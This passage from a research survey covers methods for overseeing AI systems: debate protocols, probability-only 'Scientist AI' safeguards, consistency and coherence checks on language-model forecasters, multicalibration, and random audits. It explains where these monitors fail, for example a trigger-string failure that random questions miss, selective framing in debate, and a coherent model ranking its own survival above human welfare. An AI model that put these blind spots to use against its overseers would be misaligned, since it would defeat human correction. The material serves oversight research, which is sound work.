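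Checks that expose more errors work much better. A quick random test of a matrix multiplication catches a wrong result at least half the time. In an example with assumed rates of human error, running five such tests limits the chance of accepting a wrong result to 3.3% and gives at least a 91% chance of accepting a correct one. Repeating the whole multiplication would check it exactly, but a person might make a mistake 6.2% of the time, which is above the 5% target.

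Nobody has yet measured these error rates for human reviewers. In a 2020 experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second AI played the reviewer, chose its own questions and did not follow the scoring rule. The table shows how often it accepted the first AI's initial answer unchanged. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam covers many expert subjects.

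| AI answering and AI reviewing | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 15% | 67% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 32% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 37% | 74% |

On the harder questions, Haiku's acceptance of an answer after a conversation was no evidence that the answer was right. This is why the theorem requires checks with a known chance of exposing errors.

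The method also works only on claims that are definitely true or false, so Zhang and colleagues exclude preferences and contested judgements. This means the method can't replace the forced choices and comparisons in the previous two sections.

### What the judge learns besides the verdict

A judge may take more from a debate than the verdict, even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could win by selecting true evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. They worry that selection and framing could mislead a judge without any false statement. They prove a narrower claim, that a debater can reveal information about a second question without affecting the verdict on the first.

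An honest answer can do this too, as in this simplified version of one of their examples. Suppose a bridge has four cracks, either three in the north half and one in the south or the reverse, with equal probability. A program inspects random spots and reports the first crack it finds. The report is always correct, but three times out of four the crack is in the half with more cracks. The judge asked only for a crack, but also learned about 0.19 of the one bit needed to know which half has more cracks.

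The theorems concern the 2024 debate protocol, in which one debater reports a probability for each step of a computation and the other can challenge any report. The protocol has to tolerate small errors because the debaters estimate these probabilities from samples. In the least sensitive case that Holland and colleagues consider, deviations of less than 1/2,400 leave the debater's chance of winning within about 1.3 percentage points of its correct value. But if the deviations depend on the answer to another question, they can reveal more about that answer as the debate goes on. The information revealed grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the deviation, until it reaches a fixed share of all there is to learn about the answer. With deviations of 1/2,400, reaching that share takes on the order of six million steps. The result assumes that every step has a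 probability between 1% and 99%, and that the judge doesn't already know the answer to the other question.

An overseer who records only the winner discards this difference between debates. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the critic challenge the average deviation over many steps, which exposes a persistent bias too small to notice in any single step. Honest debaters still win at least 60% of the time when their claim is true, and debaters with a detectable bias win less than 1% of the time. The remedy requires more work from the judge and covers only the kind of disclosure that Holland and colleagues studied.

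### An AI that only answers probability questions

An overseer could leave less room for selective argument by accepting only probabilities. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part would develop theories to explain data, and the other would use them to answer questions with probabilities. It could also act as a safeguard for other AI systems by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm. A simple rule could then block the action if that chance was too high.

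In principle, the overseer could ask for the probability of any statement, given any assumptions. This allows a much wider range of questions than a list of marginals does. For example, the overseer could ask directly how likely the two safeguards are to fail together. Exact answers are often intractable to compute, so the system would have to approximate many of them.

The answers would also depend on how the overseer worded the statements. Suppose a rule blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm, and an action could disrupt any of ten hospitals. The system might give each hospital a 0.5% chance of disruption, so the action would pass ten separate tests. But the chance that at least one hospital is disrupted could be anything from 0.5% to 5%. The rule could therefore allow the action if the overseer asked about each hospital separately, but block it if the overseer asked about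 all ten together.

Small differences in grammar can matter as much. In the earlier storm example, "How many people will die if the officials evacuate?" could be about learning of an evacuation or about causing one, and the two have different answers. And no one can assign a probability to "harm" until the overseer decides what counts as harm. Comparing the answers to several wordings can reveal some of these problems, but it can't show which question the overseer should have asked.

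Debate might help with that by letting an opponent object to the wording. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that prover-estimator debate lacks the Bayesian structure of Bengio's proposal, and they hope researchers can combine the advantages of both.

### The argument from a restricted vocabulary

All these protocols rely on a judge weaker than the systems it oversees. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that such oversight can never be enough, because a supervisor confined to a weak logic can't detect behaviour outside its vocabulary, and one with a rich enough vocabulary is too complex for anyone to certify.

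The part about weak supervisors rests on one proposition. Suppose a verifier judges systems only by their behavior on a fixed set of inputs, and at least one input is outside that set. Then two systems can behave identically on the set and get the same verdict, even though only one of them behaves safely on the input outside it. This follows from the definition of the verifier and applies the idea of indistinguishable systems to test inputs, so it isn't specific to AI.

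Gumbau Mezquita then extends the proposition to weak logics, on the grounds that a verifier that finishes its work can inspect only finitely many inputs. This doesn't follow, because a verifier can also read a program instead of running it. If a program's only instruction is to print 0, reading it shows what it will do on every input. A weak logic's restricted vocabulary also rules out only certain kinds of statement, and those that remain can still cover infinitely many cases. The paper itself mentions Tarski's theory of the real numbers, which is weak enough for a computer to decide every statement in it, yet can express and prove that no real number has a negative square.

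The paper also links a supervisor's blind spots to the gap between tractable and intractable logics. Some blind spots have this cause, but not all. SNOMED CT's editors, for example, could have stated that two classes are disjoint without giving up fast classification. Each blind spot therefore has to be checked separately to see whether fast reasoning requires it.

The proposition also doesn't apply directly to debate, although Gumbau Mezquita names debate as one of its targets. It requires the inspected set to be fixed in advance, whatever the system does. In cross-examination, the judge reads only 23 bits, but the critic chooses where, so the judge can reach any of the million gates. Random checks can likewise reach any requirement. These protocols can still fail if nobody can find the flaw or the argument is too sensitive. They also judge one answer at a time, which is a much more modest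 aim than certifying a system's behaviour on every possible input.

The arguments about stronger supervisors and systems that modify themselves rely on Rice's theorem. It implies that if some programs behave safely and others don't, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour is safe. This limits only methods that must work for all programs, so someone may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that it is an empirical question whether a real system ever misbehaves where its verifier can't see. An overseer could also require a proof of safety before allowing a system to change itself, but it would then have to reject some safe and useful changes because nobody could prove them safe in time.

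## Checks that look for what the questions miss

An overseer who routinely uses a narrow query language can occasionally check whether it is hiding a failure. The overseer can compare a system's answers with one another, test forecasts against recorded outcomes, bracket a hard question between two easy ones, or ask random questions from a wider language, though all four methods together still miss some failures.

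### Contradictory answers

If a forecaster gives a filter a 1% chance of failing and a 95% chance of holding, at least one of the answers is wrong, and the overseer can tell without waiting for the outcome. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) built ten *consistency checks* on this idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They took questions from forecasting sites and news articles, had a language model combine them into related groups such as A, B and "A and B", and asked the forecaster each question separately. Because they already knew the outcomes, they could also compare consistency with accuracy.

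Paleka and colleagues measure a contradiction by treating the forecaster's answers as prices offered by Hanson's logarithmic market maker (with b = 1) and calculating the largest profit a trader could guarantee. For example, suppose the forecaster gives A 50% and "not A" 60%. A trader who moves these prices to 45% and 55% gains about 0.01 whether or not A happens. Paleka and colleagues count any guaranteed profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check.

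This measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten percentage points, but they allow a profit of 0.057. Even so, the threshold allows large contradictions about rare disasters. If a forecaster gives a disaster a 0.1% chance and "no disaster" a 99% chance, the second answer implies a 1% risk, ten times the first. The forecaster still passes because the guaranteed profit is only 0.005.

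The table lists the ten checks. The last two columns show how closely violations tracked forecasting error, measured by the Brier score, across the models tested.

| Check | Condition | Answering 50% to everything | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) is the same in other words | Passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
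| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | Passes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "And" with "or" | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | Passes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "And" | P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | Passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "Or" | P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | Passes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chances of B and not B | Passes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
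| Exclusive parts | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | Fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of conditionals | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | Fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, even though its answers don't show which events are more likely. For example, its answers for A and "not A" add up to 100%, and its answers for A and for B add up to the same total as its answers for "A and B" and "A or B". To catch it, the overseer has to split an event into parts that can't happen together. "A and B" and "A and not B" together make up A, so their probabilities must add up to that of A, but this forecaster's add up to 100% instead of 50%. On the news questions, the three checks that catch this forecaster were also the best predictors of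 accuracy.

Across all the checks, the correlation between violations and error was 0.62 for the site questions and 0.49 for the news questions. Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters, and that stronger models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. The 2024 models they tested often contradicted themselves. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, failed 58% of the negation checks on the site questions.

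### Testing for every contradiction

Answers are *coherent* if some probability distribution would produce them. An overseer can test for this instead of choosing particular checks. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ran this test on 15 models. They showed each model a stock's returns for the past 60 days and asked for the chance that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. Four basic ranges give 14 different events to ask about, and the models answered each question in a separate session.

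A program then searched for the most profitable set of bets against the answers. In one case, a model gave a small fall a probability of 40.00%, a small rise 38.33%, and "a small fall or a small rise" 81.67%. The first two add up to 78.33%, so a trader can buy a bet on each, sell the combined bet and keep the difference. Spreading one unit of stake over the three bets guarantees a profit of about 0.011 units.

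This profit also measures how far the answers are from coherent ones. If it is 0.011, the overseer could remove every contradiction by moving each answer at most 1.1 percentage points, and no smaller limit would be enough. The average distance ranged from 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although the models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216.

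Andrews and Sarkar confirmed that the choice of questions matters. In one experiment, they compared groups of eight questions about two days' returns. Some groups paired "A and B" with "A and not B" for the same A, while others spread these questions over different events. Measured incoherence was 0.2 points higher in the groups that paired the questions, a difference about equal to GPT-OSS-120B's average incoherence on the one-day questions.

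The way the overseer asks also affects how coherent the answers are. A remark in the prompt such as "my gut says the probability is around 70%" could make the same model's answers about ten times as incoherent. When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions at once, the contradictions almost disappeared. This may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) concluded that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested events reliably. An overseer who wants to find contradictions should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions.

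A complete test is quick only if the events have few possible combinations of outcomes. The work grows polynomially with the number of combinations (Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*). Four days of returns have 256 combinations if each day's return falls into one of four ranges, but thirty yes-or-no events have over a billion.

Testing only small groups of answers doesn't solve this. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 100% to each of these statements:

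- A or B.
- A or not B.
- B or not A.
- Not A or not B.

Each statement rules out one of the four combinations of A and B. Any three can be true together but all four can't, so checking the answers three at a time won't reveal the inconsistency. In general, a forecaster who answers 100% to every statement on a list is coherent only if some combination of events makes all of them true. Deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-hard, so testing coherence is NP-hard too.

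The overseer can shift some of this work to the forecaster. If n answers are coherent, some list of at most n + 1 combinations, each with a probability, reproduces all of them. For thirty answers, the list has at most 31 entries, and the overseer can check it quickly. But finding the list may be too hard, even for an honest forecaster.

### Why removing contradictions may not help

Even if inconsistent models are less accurate, making a model's answers more consistent may not improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. Their program asked the model several related questions, replaced the answers with the prices that a profit-seeking trader would set, and returned the new answer to the original question. The model became more consistent on the checks the program corrected for, but it did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate in its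 forecasts.

We might have expected otherwise because the trader's profit is guaranteed. In the earlier example, changing the forecasts for A and "not A" from 50% and 60% to 45% and 55% improves their total logarithmic score by 0.01 whether or not A happens. But only the total is guaranteed to improve. If A happens, the forecast for A is worse at 45% than it was at 50%.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by using the reasoning behind the answers. They asked a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 about groups of related events, then trained a smaller model to read the forecaster's reasoning about all of them and revise its forecasts. The table compares the results with those of other methods, and a decrease is an improvement.

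| Method | Brier score | Totals that should be 100% | Forecasts in impossible order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Two of the methods removed every violation, but one barely improved accuracy and the other made it worse. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their trained model, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. So most of the gain seems to have come from the evidence in the reasoning rather than from consistency.

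Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. According to *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training an 8-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of past questions reduced its violations of Paleka and colleagues' checks by 15%, although it did worse on the negation check.

### Coherent falsehoods

No consistency check can catch a forecaster whose answers are false but fit together. For example, the two forecasters who disagreed about whether the filter and the monitor fail independently are both coherent, and would still be coherent if the overseer asked about every combination, but at most one of them can be right about the danger. Andrews and Sarkar give the more extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

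Andrews explains that this limit is built into the method. Bruno de Finetti proved that answers are coherent exactly when no set of bets guarantees a profit against them. So once answers pass this test, no further analysis of the same answers can show that they are incoherent.

The same is true of preferences. Andrews describes a test in which a model spends a budget at several different sets of prices. If it buys X when it could have afforded Y, its choice shows that it ranks X at least as high as Y. A utility function can fit all the choices if and only if these comparisons never lead to a contradiction. In experiments from 2023 that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 came within 0.3% of a perfect score on average. But a model that consistently ranked its own survival above human welfare could also get a perfect score.

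### Passing a stated set of tests

To detect a coherent falsehood, the overseer has to compare the answers with something outside them. If outcomes are available, the overseer can state in advance which tests a forecaster must pass. *Multicalibration* requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group on a given list, as well as overall.

Suppose a forecaster gives every attack on a filter a 1% chance of success. Half the attacks are in English and succeed 0.2% of the time, and the other half are in other languages and succeed 1.8% of the time. The forecasts are calibrated overall, because 1% of all attacks succeed, but not within either group. The overseer will find the error if it lists the two groups. Otherwise, the forecaster can be multicalibrated for every group the overseer does list and still make this mistake.

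Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, turned this into a more general guarantee. Take a random case and attach either its real outcome or a simulated one, drawn with the forecaster's own probability. A test is a program that reads the case and the outcome and prints 1 or 0. The forecaster passes if

|P(test prints 1 on real outcomes) − P(test prints 1 on simulated outcomes)| ≤ ε

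for every test on the list. In the filter example, consider the test "the attack is not in English and it succeeds". It prints 1 in 0.9% of real cases and 0.5% of simulated ones. The difference is 0.4 percentage points, so the forecaster fails if ε is 0.1% and passes if ε is 1%.

The forecaster's error within the group is this difference divided by the group's share of cases, or 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 points. A small ε can therefore hide a large error in a rare group, just as a small total variation distance can.

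Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access for the tester. The table shows how large a predictor may need to be to pass, according to their constructions, where s is the size of the tests, q the number of questions a test may ask the predictor, d the length of a case's description, and c a constant.

| Access | What the tester receives besides the case and outcome | Size of predictor that suffices |
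|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | About s/ε² |
| Sample | The forecast for that case | About s/ε² |
| Oracle | Forecasts for other cases the tester chooses | s × q^(c/ε²) |
| Code | The predictor's program | d^(2^(c/ε²)) |

"Outcome Indistinguishability" proves that passing tests with sample access is essentially the same as multicalibration. The sizes of the predictors don't depend on how complicated the real world is.

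To build such a predictor, the developer starts with any forecasts and looks for a test that distinguishes the simulated outcomes from the real ones. If there is one, it shows which way the forecasts are wrong, so the developer corrects them and searches again. Each correction makes measurable progress, so the process ends after about 1/ε² rounds. With oracle access, each test may query the current predictor q times, so the next predictor has to include q copies of the current one, and its size can grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

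Some growth of this kind seems unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues prove that there are quick tests with oracle access that no polynomial-time predictor can pass, assuming that randomised programs can't solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time. In their proof, the tester uses the predictor's answers to easy cases to check its answers to slightly harder ones, and repeats this with harder and harder cases. The tester does little work at each step, but a predictor must solve the hardest cases correctly to pass.

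A stronger version of the result assumes that counting groups of k mutual friends in a network of n people takes time that grows roughly like n^(ck). The Exponential Time Hypothesis supported that assumption until it was refuted in October 2026. The refutation weakens the stronger version but doesn't affect the result about PSPACE.

Auditors should be able to ask a forecasting system about cases they choose, because they can then run stronger tests with the same computing power. Dwork and colleagues use their result to argue for this access when courts rely on risk scores.

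Forecasts can pass every quick test and still be far from the truth. Suppose half of all attacks are certain to succeed and half are certain to fail, but no quick program can tell which is which. A forecaster who always answers 50% passes every quick test, although the true probability is always 0% or 100%. An overseer limited to quick programs couldn't forecast any better, but an attacker who knew which attacks would succeed could.

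Richer forecasts also need more data. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) studies quantities with k levels, which roughly means they take k successive answers to pin down. If the permitted error is ε, the number of cases needed grows at least about as fast as 1/ε^(k+2), even with a small collection of groups. For two levels, halving the permitted error takes about 16 times as many cases. Most of this theory concerns yes-or-no outcomes. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) lists efficient versions for many possible outcomes, and for systems that generate text, among the open problems.

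The guarantee also covers only the outcomes that someone records. If the records for the filter and the monitor come from separate attacks, no test can show whether the two fail together.

### A quick yes, no or "don't know"

Another approach keeps a fast, restricted language but detects when it is too weak to answer. In *Knowledge Compilation and Theory Approximation*, Kautz and Selman (1996) translate a set of logical statements into *Horn* rules. A Horn rule either draws a single conclusion, as in "if A and B, then C", or rules out a combination. A program can work out what follows from such rules in time proportional to their length, but the rules can't express "A or B".

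Kautz and Selman therefore use two approximations of the original statements. One is weaker, so whatever follows from it also follows from the originals. The other is stronger, so whatever doesn't follow from it doesn't follow from the originals either. If neither approximation settles a question, the program returns "don't know" or starts a slower, exact method.

Suppose an overseer knows that the filter or the monitor failed, that an alarm sounded if the filter failed, and that an alarm sounded if the monitor failed. The best weaker approximation of this knowledge is "an alarm sounded". One of the best stronger ones is "the filter failed and an alarm sounded".

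| Does it follow that… | From the weaker approximation | From the stronger approximation | Quick answer | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an alarm sounded? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the monitor failed? | No | No | No | No |
| the filter failed? | No | Yes | Don't know | No |
| the filter or the monitor failed? | No | Yes | Don't know | Yes |

The quick answers are never wrong, and "don't know" appears exactly when the restriction has lost something that matters to the question. It means that the two approximations disagree, so it avoids the ambiguity that Levesque and Brachman had objected to when a time limit produces an "unknown".

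Kautz and Selman tested the method on 40 sets of random statements chosen to be hard, using approximations even simpler than Horn rules. These settled between 66% and 88% of questions with two or three parts. For the largest sets, with 200 variables, answering 1,000 two-part questions exactly took about 3 hours and 36 minutes without the approximations and 55 seconds with them. Preparing the approximations took about an hour and five minutes, so the method saved time even on a single batch.

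Preparation can take much more computation. Finding the best approximations is NP-hard, and the weaker one can be exponentially long. In Kautz and Selman's example, anyone who is a computer scientist, a philosopher and a psychologist is a cognitive scientist. Anyone who reads John McCarthy is a computer scientist or a cognitive scientist, anyone who reads Daniel Dennett is a philosopher or a cognitive scientist, and anyone who reads Stephen Kosslyn is a psychologist or a cognitive scientist. The best weaker approximation needs eight rules, because each rule can use either "is a computer scientist" or "reads McCarthy", and has the same kind of choice for the other two subjects. With thirty subjects instead of three, it would need over a billion rules.

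Adding a few new words solves the problem in this case. If a "computer science buff" is anyone who is a computer scientist or reads McCarthy, and the other two kinds of buff are defined similarly, then one rule is enough to express that anyone who is all three is a cognitive scientist. Each subject then needs only two more short rules. But Kautz and Selman prove, under a standard assumption, that no such trick can work for every set of statements.

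An overseer can treat probabilities the same way. In the earlier hospital example, the limit was 1%, and the chance of disrupting at least one of the ten hospitals was between 0.5% and 5%. The limit lies inside this range, so the quick answer is "don't know", and the overseer should ask about all ten hospitals together. If each hospital had only a 0.05% chance of disruption, the top of the range would be 0.5%, and the overseer could allow the action without asking anything else.

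Both approximations reflect only what people have entered into the system, so they can't reveal what they left out. If a link is missing, as some are in SNOMED CT, even the exact method would return a definite "no".

### Random questions from a wider language

An overseer who doesn't know where to look can occasionally ask random questions from a wider query language. If a share p of these questions would expose a failure, the chance that n independent ones expose it at least once is

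1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1% and n at 300, this is about 95%. At $8 and five minutes per answer, the 300 questions would cost $2,400 and take 25 hours if the overseer asked them one after another. The result doesn't depend on the number of possible questions, so the overseer can sample from a language with far too many questions to ask them all.

Whether the check works then depends on p, which may be tiny. Suppose thirty events all look like independent coin tosses, but one group of three has a hidden link of the kind described earlier, which no question about one or two events can reveal. There are 4,060 groups of three, so 300 different questions about such groups have only a 7% chance of including the right one. If the link is among five events instead, 300 questions about groups of five have a 0.2% chance.

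The overseer could ask about larger groups instead. A random group of fifteen events includes a given group of three about one time in nine. But the hidden link then changes the chance that all fifteen happen from 1 in 32,768 to 1 in 16,384, and the overseer would find it very hard to tell which answer is right. A system might also misbehave only when a text contains one eight-letter string. There are about 209 billion of these, so random questions would almost certainly never trigger the failure.

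The overseer also has to recognise wrong answers. If it notices only one in ten, a failure that occurs on 1% of questions is caught on only 0.1%, and the chance of finding it with 300 questions falls from 95% to 26%. The obvious way to check forecasts is against outcomes, but each outcome provides little evidence. Suppose every event in a series has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. Under the quadratic score, it takes about 340 events for the expected difference between their scores to reach twice its standard error.

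### What wide questioning costs now

AI systems have made it much easier to write such questions and look up the answers. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. AI agents searched the web and turned the texts into 14,073 draft questions about the last months of 2025. Other agents removed duplicates and questions that were trivial, ambiguous or hard to settle, which left 1,499. After the period ended, another group of agents looked up what had happened.

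An expert then checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand. From these, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were well formed and that the agents settled about 95% correctly. The forecasting site Metaculus has to annul about 8% of its questions, twice the estimated share of badly formed questions among the automatic ones. Even with AI assistance, the expert's checks took an average of 13 minutes each, so 300 questions would take 65 hours. In a careful audit, judging the answers may therefore take more effort than collecting them.

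A 5% error rate in recorded outcomes is good enough for comparing forecasters, but it causes trouble in a search for rare failures. If 1% of questions expose a failure, an audit of 300 questions should include about three that do. The agents would also record the wrong outcome for about fifteen questions, so someone would have to check surprising results by hand.

The selection of questions limits the audit even more. The agents kept only about one draft in nine, and rejected a question unless they were very confident that an agent could later settle it. This excluded the questions whose answers are hardest to check, which may be where a failure is most likely to go unnoticed. The topics also followed the news, with many questions about regulation, markets and diplomacy and few about science or technology. The 95% guarantee applies only to the kinds of question that an audit samples.

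Asking additional questions can also improve forecasts, much as asking each expert an extra question improves pooled forecasts. When Bosse and colleagues had an AI research and answer three to five smaller questions before each main question, Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

An auditor can also search for failures instead of sampling at random. Paleka and colleagues suggest using an adversarial AI to choose the checks it expects a forecaster to fail, and Andrews suggests that a second model could propose new problems based on earlier results. This may find a rare failure much sooner than random questions would. But if the search finds nothing, the auditor can't calculate how likely it was to miss a failure, because nobody knows which failures the searching AI can find.
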